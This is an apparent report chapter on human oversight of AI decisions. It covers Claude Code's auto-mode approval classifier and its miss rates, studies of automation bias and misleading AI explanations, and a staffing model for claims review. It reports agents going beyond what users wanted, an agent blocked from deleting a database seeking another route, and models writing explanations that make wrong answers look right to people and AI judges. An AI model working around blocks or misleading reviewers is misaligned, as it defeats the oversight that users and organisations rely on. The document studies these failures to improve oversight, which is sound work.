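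In real use, people reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate is partly to be expected. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they see no danger in it. The gap still suggests that people think harder about plans, which come up less often and give them more information.

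The testers in this experiment had no database or customers of their own to lose, so a developer protecting a live system might look harder. Each person saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether some people are reliably good at spotting them. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, some of the fall reflects who they were rather than fatigue.

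Anthropic also published no comparison of false alarms from the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% but been unusable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports separate figures that are somewhat reassuring. An earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be half that or nearly double.

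The company also gains from fewer interruptions, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and agents that can run for hours without stopping make the company's newer models more useful. But the experiment's limits would have to distort the results enormously to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

Data from real sessions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits.

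### Automated approval with a person behind it

Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, sorts decisions by whether they need a check. The agent can read and search files without one because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, where version control lets the user undo the changes. Everything else, including shell commands and messages to outside services, goes to the classifier. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower step then reconsiders only what the filter blocked.

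The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward approving an action. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts a person for input.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An organisation that automates its approvals therefore still has to specify what its people have authorised.

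In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described risk-based screening as an academic idea that no product had adopted. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode. In every mode, a person must still approve some actions, such as using tools that an organisation has set to "ask".

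*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes three customers that add their own rules. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands. At Garner Health, a platform manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for ordinary work but checks every action by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure.

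Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is sensible even though people caught so little in the experiment, because an engineer who checks a few commands on a system they know, and would have to repair, is in a much better position than a tester facing the fiftieth prompt of the day. However, the experiment did not test the advice.

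People who stop approving each action may also change how they watch the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

### The dispute over human approval

Green argues that the problem is more fundamental than reviewer fatigue. He reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds little evidence that people can provide the oversight any of these policies require. People often follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't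 eliminate it.

Green also argues that if everyone believes a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have to fix or reject. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the software companies blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use it. Green thinks the owner of a system that needs frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

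Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with experiments showing that people can oversee it, and then submit the justification to public review. The evidence behind this argument isn't all negative. Green cites one evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of the evidence concerns risk scores and older automation, not AI agents, but the Claude Code experiment found the same weakness in human oversight in a very different setting.

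Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, reaches a similar view of repeated approvals from experience. In an interview with The Register, summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he described the problem as normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. For example, a new nurse runs to every alarm but stops responding after weeks of false ones, and eventually one is real. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to stop paying attention in the same way, and quickly.

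This fits the fall from 17% to 5% in the Claude Code experiment, but it explains the low starting point less well, unless the testers had already picked up the habit at work.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible, even if nobody approved the script. Amazon relies on automatic limits to stop bad actions. It bans destructive actions outright, caps each agent's access, and narrows permissions further for each task. The Next Web reports that an agent refused permission to delete a database tends to look for another way. Brandwine says that explaining why the action would cause harm works much better than a bare refusal.

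Brandwine gives no figures. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that these services are worth less if a person must approve every step. Judging by its reported code safety reset after the March outages, Amazon has not given up on human checks.

Green's argument also applies to named ownership. An employee told to use an agent may have had no say in choosing or configuring it, and can be made a scapegoat as easily as a reviewer can.

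Mitchell and colleagues accept that oversight of agents is failing but blame the way companies build and deploy them. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow and present it in whatever form suits the agent. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The problem can also reinforce itself. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

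Several of their remedies concern when a person should step in. An organisation can define what an agent may do alone, have it finish a unit of work before presenting all the changes together, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and require explicit verification before a consequential step. Other remedies concern screens and working conditions.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people assess the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent. They agree with critics who want better tools, but argue that tools can't remove the fatigue of a long session. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, because that would require advances nobody has demonstrated.

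It is still uncertain how much redesign can achieve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and that little of it examines how people oversee AI in real work. Green thinks some improvement is likely but doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem.

Brandwine, Green, and Mitchell and colleagues all agree that having a person repeatedly click "approve" is a poor safeguard. None proposes to let AI run without limits, and Brandwine's restrictions on agents closely resemble the bounded autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. When something goes wrong, all three also extend responsibility beyond the person who clicked. Brandwine extends it to whoever deployed the agent, Green to leaders and vendors, and Mitchell and colleagues to developers and the organisations that use their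 products.

They differ most over what an organisation must show before it relies on a reviewer. Green's demand for evidence is the most useful to a firm without a regulator. At the claims desk, reviewers who spend nine minutes on each of 200 refusals a day, or 1,800 minutes in total, should catch about 83% of the errors. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the review would save only about 860 minutes a day. They must catch at least 28% for the review to save as much time as it takes, and the firm can test whether they do before relying on them.

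## Designing the review so that a person can find the errors

The claims desk's 83% catch rate for refusals is based on the assumption that a reviewer with nine minutes and the file will find most of the errors. Physicians did much worse in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some containing planted errors. They missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal properly with the errors. If the claims desk's reviewers did equally badly, they would catch fewer than three of the eight wrong refusals a day instead of nearly seven.

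The physicians started from a finished reply that needed only their approval. A firm can give its reviewers a better starting point by choosing what they see and when.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the AI

A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a file can check whether the recommendation follows from the summary. If the summary leaves out the page the claim depends on, a wrong recommendation will look correct.

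The AI's account of its own reasons is also a poor guide. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested three language models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Across ten datasets, the models' explanations were often unstable and only weakly related to what had driven the answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to explain a wrong answer often made it look right by reframing the question and picking out favourable details, which misled both people and AI evaluators. Those models are old, but a claims AI that must write a rationale for every decision is doing the same task whenever its decision is wrong.

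A firm might ask a second AI to check the first one's summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with AI-written notes of medical consultations. They gave AI checkers pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checkers rated the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a result of 0.5. The checkers achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

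Rewording the instructions didn't help much. The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive of two methods found only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors. A claims firm should therefore give reviewers the original documents and a list of the facts that decide a claim under the policy.

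Giving the reviewer the original documents doesn't make them fully independent, because the AI has usually read the same documents. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) describes MIT research in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, argues that a second reader makes patients safer only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

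Suppose a reviewer working alone would misjudge 10% of refusals. If those mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the reviewer would share, on average, fewer than one of its eight daily errors, but could share all eight if both misread the same unclear clause or blurred photograph. In that case, a phone call to the claimant can catch more of these errors than another careful reading of the file.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

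A popular remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such steps, including deciding first, with AI advice that came with ordinary explanations. Taken together, the forcing steps reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

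A newer experiment with medical staff found no such benefit (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The researchers call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

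All of them had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. Those who judged first caught 52%, and the others caught 65%.

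In the group that judged first, the accuracy of participants' first answers did not fall significantly during the experiment, but in the last three blocks their final answers, given after seeing the AI's, were less accurate than their first ones. On balance, then, people who had heard the sound correctly gave up the right answer when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked.

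Scores varied widely within each group of 24, and the averages for the last block are compatible with anything from a 2-point benefit to a 27-point loss from judging first. The result therefore doesn't show that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely under these conditions. The AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would, and participants had none of the other information a doctor has about a patient.

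In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who could overrule it were right only 81% of the time, so their review made the results worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block and the second standard in the other three.

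The claims AI gets 192 of its 200 daily refusals right. If reviewers objected to 5% of those 192, they would raise about ten false objections a day, more than the about seven real errors they catch. The firm therefore needs a way to settle disagreements other than letting the reviewer reconsider while looking at the AI's answer.

The firm could send each disagreement to a second reviewer who sees neither answer. Reviewing about 16 files a day at nine minutes each would take just under two and a half hours. This is worth the time if it preserves about one correct objection a week that the first reviewer would otherwise have dropped. It also gives the firm a practical reason to have reviewers judge each file before they see the AI's answer, because otherwise a disagreement is not informative.

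### Explanations and deference

Many firms add a written explanation to each AI recommendation in the hope that reviewers will spot bad reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real entries to a global health competition. One group worked without AI, one received a recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and one received the same recommendation with a written rationale. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* reports that the recommendations came from GPT-4 and that 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not.

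Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. In the 2025 version of the paper, both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI, but explanations did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Screeners who read explanations also wrongly rejected substantially more entries.

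Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the research, reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 54% for screeners who never saw its recommendations. If so, the explanations barely changed overall agreement, and the harm came from screeners deferring more to the AI's rejections. "Wrong" here means that the screener disagreed with a panel of four experts, who may themselves have misjudged some entries.

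This pattern should worry a claims firm because its AI would be writing persuasive arguments for refusing claims, and people often don't contest wrong refusals.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations increased reliance on the AI without improving accuracy, this time on simpler tasks. In the experiment, 320 online participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People with explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy was about the same in all four conditions.

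Sources seem to help people find an AI's errors more than explanations do. Liao, Lombrozo, Russakovsky and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, but people relied less on wrong answers when the AI also gave its sources. A claims reviewer can open page 3 of a cited report and see whether it supports a refusal, but an explanation without sources gives them nothing to check it against.

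Expertise also gives reviewers some protection against doubtful explanations. In a dermatology study described by DHInsights, people without medical knowledge found plausible but doubtful explanations convincing, while trained clinicians were much more likely to resist explanations that clashed with their own judgement.

### Confidence figures

A firm can replace the explanation with a number showing how likely the AI's answer is to be right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) discusses experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when they saw its confidence instead. In August 2026 the researchers posted a revised paper that dropped the phrase "persuasion paradox" and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they compared were not statistically significant (p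 = 0.055). Chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in 18. The result is promising, but a firm shouldn't expect its own catch rate to double.

Marusich and colleagues also cite their own 2024 research, in which information about uncertainty improved people's decisions compared with a prediction alone.

A confidence figure has to describe the case in front of the reviewer. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had a single accuracy figure for the whole system, and it was badly wrong by the second block. The claims AI is also right on 96% of refusals, but that average doesn't show which eight of the day's 200 are wrong. The firm could group refusals by the AI's confidence score and show reviewers how often careful checkers upheld recent refusals in the same group. If the AI starts making more errors, those figures will fall, as long as the firm keeps checking refusals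 and updating the figures.

### Written reasons for agreeing

If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to override the AI but can agree with one click, agreeing is easier. The firm can remove this bias by asking for a reason for either decision. None of the experiments above tested this rule, so the argument for it is based on incentives and arithmetic.

Suppose each written reason takes two minutes. For 200 refusals, that adds 400 minutes a day. Catching a wrong refusal saves 790 minutes, so to break even the rule would have to raise the catch rate by about six percentage points, from 83% to nearly 90%. If each reason took 30 seconds, an increase of less than two points would be enough.

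The firm should therefore keep the reason short and make it hard to fake. A reviewer can write "I agree with the assessment" in a few seconds, and it doesn't show that they checked anything. If they have to mark the page that settles the claim, they must at least find a page to mark, and an auditor can check whether it does settle the claim.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments on having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer used different comparisons. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared cognitive forcing with AI advice that included explanations, which can increase deference on their own. Schlicker and colleagues compared it with AI advice that gave only "normal" or "abnormal". Forcing may help mainly by counteracting persuasive explanations, in which case a firm that removes the explanations would gain less from forcing. The 2021 result also pooled three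 forcing designs, so it can't establish how much judging first contributed.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. It showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did better on tasks that involved creating content. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference overall.

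Most of these experiments used systems that are now badly out of date, and stronger AI makes it more likely that a reviewer is the weaker partner. The pattern fits the first block of the heart-sound experiment, where the AI was better and review made the results worse. It fits the later blocks less well, because the participants were better than the AI and still did worse when working with it. A reviewer apparently needs to know when they are the better judge, and these participants had a reassuring 96% in mind and increasingly doubted themselves.

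Time pressure may explain some of the poor results elsewhere. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* (2026) describes experiments in which a 30-second timer made people 12 percentage points less likely to correct a faulty AI on reasoning problems. Asking people to judge first won't help much if they have no time to form a judgement.

These differences favour review by a person who has time, knows the task well and can check the evidence directly. A claims file often allows that check, because a policy and a fire report can settle a question in a way that a faint heart murmur can't. Testers in the Claude Code experiment had far less evidence to check because they saw only bare commands.

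### A review screen for one refused claim

Suppose the AI recommends refusing a $12,000 claim for a burnt kitchen. The policy covers fire damage only if the home had a working smoke alarm, and the claimant left that question blank on the form. Page 3 of the fire service's report says that the alarm was sounding when the crew arrived, so the refusal is wrong. The reviewer works through the screen in this order, with no countdown:

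1. The reviewer opens the policy, the claim form, the photographs and the fire report. The screen contains no AI summary, so the AI can't steer the reviewer away from page 3. The findings of Teofili and colleagues on unreliable self-explanations support this choice.

2. The reviewer answers four questions taken from the policy: whether it was in force, whether fire caused the damage, whether the home had a working alarm, and whether any exclusion applies. For each answer they mark a page. The form doesn't answer the third question, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere and has a good chance of reaching the fire report. Fox and colleagues found that checking facts one at a time helped AI checkers find omissions, which is only indirect evidence that it helps people.

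3. The reviewer chooses to pay, to refuse or to ask the claimant for more information, and the system saves this first decision permanently. *To Trust or to Think* supports judging first and the heart-sound experiment doesn't. The firm keeps the step mainly because it needs an untouched first answer to compare with the AI's.

4. The AI's recommendation appears as "Refuse: smoke alarm condition, claim form, page 2", with a link to the page. The reviewer can see at once that the AI relied on a blank box. The work of Lane and colleagues and of Marusich and colleagues counts against adding a persuasive paragraph, and the experiment by Liao and colleagues supports the link.

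5. Beside the recommendation is a record of similar cases, such as "Checkers upheld 41 of the last 50 refusals with this score". It reminds the reviewer that refusals like this one are often wrong. The evidence that such figures help is encouraging but weak.

6. If the reviewer and the AI agree, the reviewer marks the page that settles the claim and closes the file. If they disagree, as they should here, the reviewer marks a page in the same way and the file goes to a second reviewer, who gets the documents and the four questions but neither answer. This happens even if the first reviewer has changed their mind since seeing the recommendation. The heart-sound experiment supports the rule, because participants so often gave up correct answers.

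The firm should compare this screen with its existing one before adopting it everywhere, because features that work well separately may not work well together. It can assign refusals to the two screens at random and have someone carefully recheck the results, or plant known errors in both queues. To reliably tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, it needs about 80 wrong refusals on each screen. With eight real ones a day, collecting enough for both screens takes about a month.

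## Staffing the review with enough time, training and authority

The screen for the burnt kitchen claim helps only if the reviewer has time to open the fire report. A rule that a person checks every decision commits the firm to a number of staff, which it can work out from three figures:

reviewers at work = decisions a day × minutes per decision ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

If the claims desk spends 4.3 minutes on each of its 1,000 daily decisions, the reading takes about 72 hours. The earlier figure of nine people is enough only if each reads for eight hours without stopping. Suppose breaks, meetings and messages leave each reviewer 6.5 productive hours. The desk then needs 11 reviewers at work each day. If holidays, illness and training take up 15% of their working days, it must employ 13.

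The same checking model shows what the desk would get from smaller and larger teams.

| Minutes per decision | Hours of review a day | Reviewers at work | Errors caught out of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 17 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 33 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 4.3 | 72 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 150 | 23.1 | 16.7 |

A manager who cuts the check to 30 seconds saves nearly ten salaries, and reviewers still sign every file, but they miss about 18 of the 20 errors. They may miss more, because the model is based on reviewers searching from the first second, and a reviewer who needs half a minute to open the documents has no time left to check them.

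Sorting the decisions into four tiers and sending disagreements to a second reviewer would take about 63 hours of reviewer time a day, so ten reviewers would need to be on duty.

The firm should run a trial to decide how many minutes reviewers get per decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, points out that a check takes longer when it needs more judgement. For example, deciding whether a driver in a photo is breaking the law takes longer than confirming that the photo shows someone driving. The firm can give experienced adjusters old files with known errors, set no time limit, and record how long they take to find each error in each kind of claim.

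### Peaks and queues

Eleven reviewers can read about 1,000 files a day, so they have no spare capacity if an average of 1,000 claims arrive each day. Suppose 1,300 arrive on Monday and 925 on each of the other four days. About 300 files are left over on Monday evening, and the reviewers don't catch up until Friday. If the manager insists on an empty queue every evening, the reviewers have only 3.3 minutes for each file on Monday, and they miss two or three more errors that day than at their normal pace.

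The firm could let claims wait where a few days' delay does little harm, borrow three or four trained people on Mondays, or stop individually reviewing the files where a mistake would do the least harm. It should choose before Monday, because reviewers who face a long queue without instructions will probably read faster.

Waits also build up within a day. For a single reviewer whose files arrive at random and vary widely in how long they take, standard queueing theory puts the average wait at ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ (rho) is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 4.3-minute reviews, a file waits 17 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 82 minutes at 95%. Waits are much shorter when several reviewers share a queue, but they still climb steeply once the reviewers are busy nearly all the time. A claim can wait that long, but if a customer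 is on the phone, the firm has to pay reviewers to be idle some of the time.

### Attention over a shift

A reviewer at the claims desk reads about 91 files a day, and on average fewer than two contain an error. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when failures are this rare. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Reading a claim is more active than watching a pointer, so reviewers' attention may decline at a different pace. In the Claude Code experiment, which is closer to modern review, testers also blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

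If tiredness raises the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 7.5 in the afternoon, the catch rate then falls from 58% to 44%, and about 1.4 more errors escape each day. An extra daily 15-minute break for all 11 reviewers takes 165 minutes of their time. That time is justified if the break prevents one escaped error every three or four days.

The EDPS also suggests awareness checkpoints, short tasks that make an operator engage with the system again. In its example, X-ray screening software adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The paper gives no figures for how many more real threats screeners then find.

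Breaks and checkpoints do little to help when the whole job is dull. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they looked for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, settled borderline grades, or chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches would suit a claims desk, but the third would draw reviewers away from difficult files, which may well contain more of the errors.

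Faas and colleagues connect these reactions to SMART, a model from work design research. Under this model, good work is stimulating, lets people develop mastery, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. For example, a claims reviewer might check refusals in the morning and decide suspected fraud cases without the AI in the afternoon. They could also discuss hard files with a colleague and learn how contested claims ended. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas, so the claim that a better job also raises the catch rate is still a hypothesis.

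### Choosing reviewers

Both papers use four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 for an effective overseer. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example) and intend to do the job properly.

Reviewers usually need experience of doing the work they review. Someone who has settled fire claims knows that a blank box about a smoke alarm isn't evidence that there was no alarm, but someone trained only to use the review screen may accept the blank as a reason to refuse the claim. Experienced adjusters cost more, and a firm that automates their work may have fewer of them over time.

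A reviewer's good intentions depend partly on who employs them. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A reviewer may therefore share the firm's bias towards refusing claims even without pressure from a manager.

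Reviewers should not report to the team that built the AI or to a claims manager who has promised faster decisions. The EDPS also cites Laux's proposal to rotate people through oversight roles or limit their terms, so that they don't grow too close to those they oversee.

Some firms add a second reviewer for important decisions, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. In the checking model, two reviewers who spend 4.3 minutes each catch 82% of errors, the same share as one reviewer who spends 8.6 minutes. A second reviewer is therefore worth the extra coordination only if they notice errors that the first would miss even with unlimited time, which is more likely if the two have different backgrounds.

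### Training on known failures

The EDPS recommends that training cover how the system works, what it can't do, and what the operator may do about a bad output. Training should include real cases in which the system was wrong, because research has found that direct experience of failures during training can reduce automation bias. The claims desk could use its own errors that escaped review, such as a refusal based on a blank box, a payment sent twice, or a clause the AI read too broadly. It should mix these with correct decisions, or trainees will learn to object to everything.

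Reviewers also need to know which kind of mistake matters more. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that misses a case of breast cancer. A claims firm that cares most about wrongful refusals should tell its reviewers that.

Giving 13 reviewers two hours of training a month takes 26 staff hours. At the claims desk, the training is worth the time if reviewers catch three more errors a month out of roughly 420, which is a modest target. However, Green found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, which is a reason not to cut the minutes per file in exchange.

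### Power to stop a decision

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS also said that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

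Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Better screens or more training would not have been enough, because staff could have understood the errors and in theory had the power to stop them.

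At the claims desk, a reviewer's objection should stop a refusal immediately, and the claims manager should not be able to veto the second reviewer's decision on the objection. A reviewer who finds several refusals in a morning that rely on the same misread clause should also be able to hold all refusals under that clause until someone has examined the AI.

The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A firm can reduce that fear by promising in writing not to penalize anyone for an override made in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. Reviewers will believe the promise only if managers keep it the first time an override costs the firm money.

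### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 the newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. It described PxDx, or "procedure to diagnosis", a system that the US health insurer Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. PxDx checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for that test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial.

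According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches. One former doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. Another doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

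If reviewers had the same chance of finding errors as the claims desk, they would catch about one wrong denial in 250 with a 1.2-second check. Reviewing 300,000 files for 4.3 minutes each would take roughly 80 full-time reviewers two months. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors.

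The savings came from claims that Cigna had previously paid without reading them, because a proper review cost more than the bill. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed one after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. Cigna rejected his first appeal, but an outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

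Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for correctly coded claims and, because it runs after treatment, never denies care. Cigna (2023) later added that the process covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures, and Cigna (2025) denied in court papers that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't offer another. They say medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

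ProPublica's report doesn't establish how many of the denials were wrong. A simple matching rule may be right most of the time, and Muney said Cigna's rule identified claims the company was entitled to refuse. But if a doctor spends only a second on a denial, their signature isn't evidence of whether the denial was correct.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx satisfied this. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument, holding that under that wording a doctor who merely "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision has not made the decision. The court added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent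 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed the patients' allegations were true. It has not found that the reviews took 1.2 seconds. It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and it removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their cases. The other three could continue with claims that Cigna breached its duties under federal benefits law, and two of them could also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

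The two sides in the case were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to represent everyone affected, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit in Connecticut involves many of the same documents and witnesses.

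The claim under federal benefits law relies partly on Cigna's own plan documents. Similarly, a firm may create a duty by promising customers that a person will decide, even if no statute requires it to review its decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

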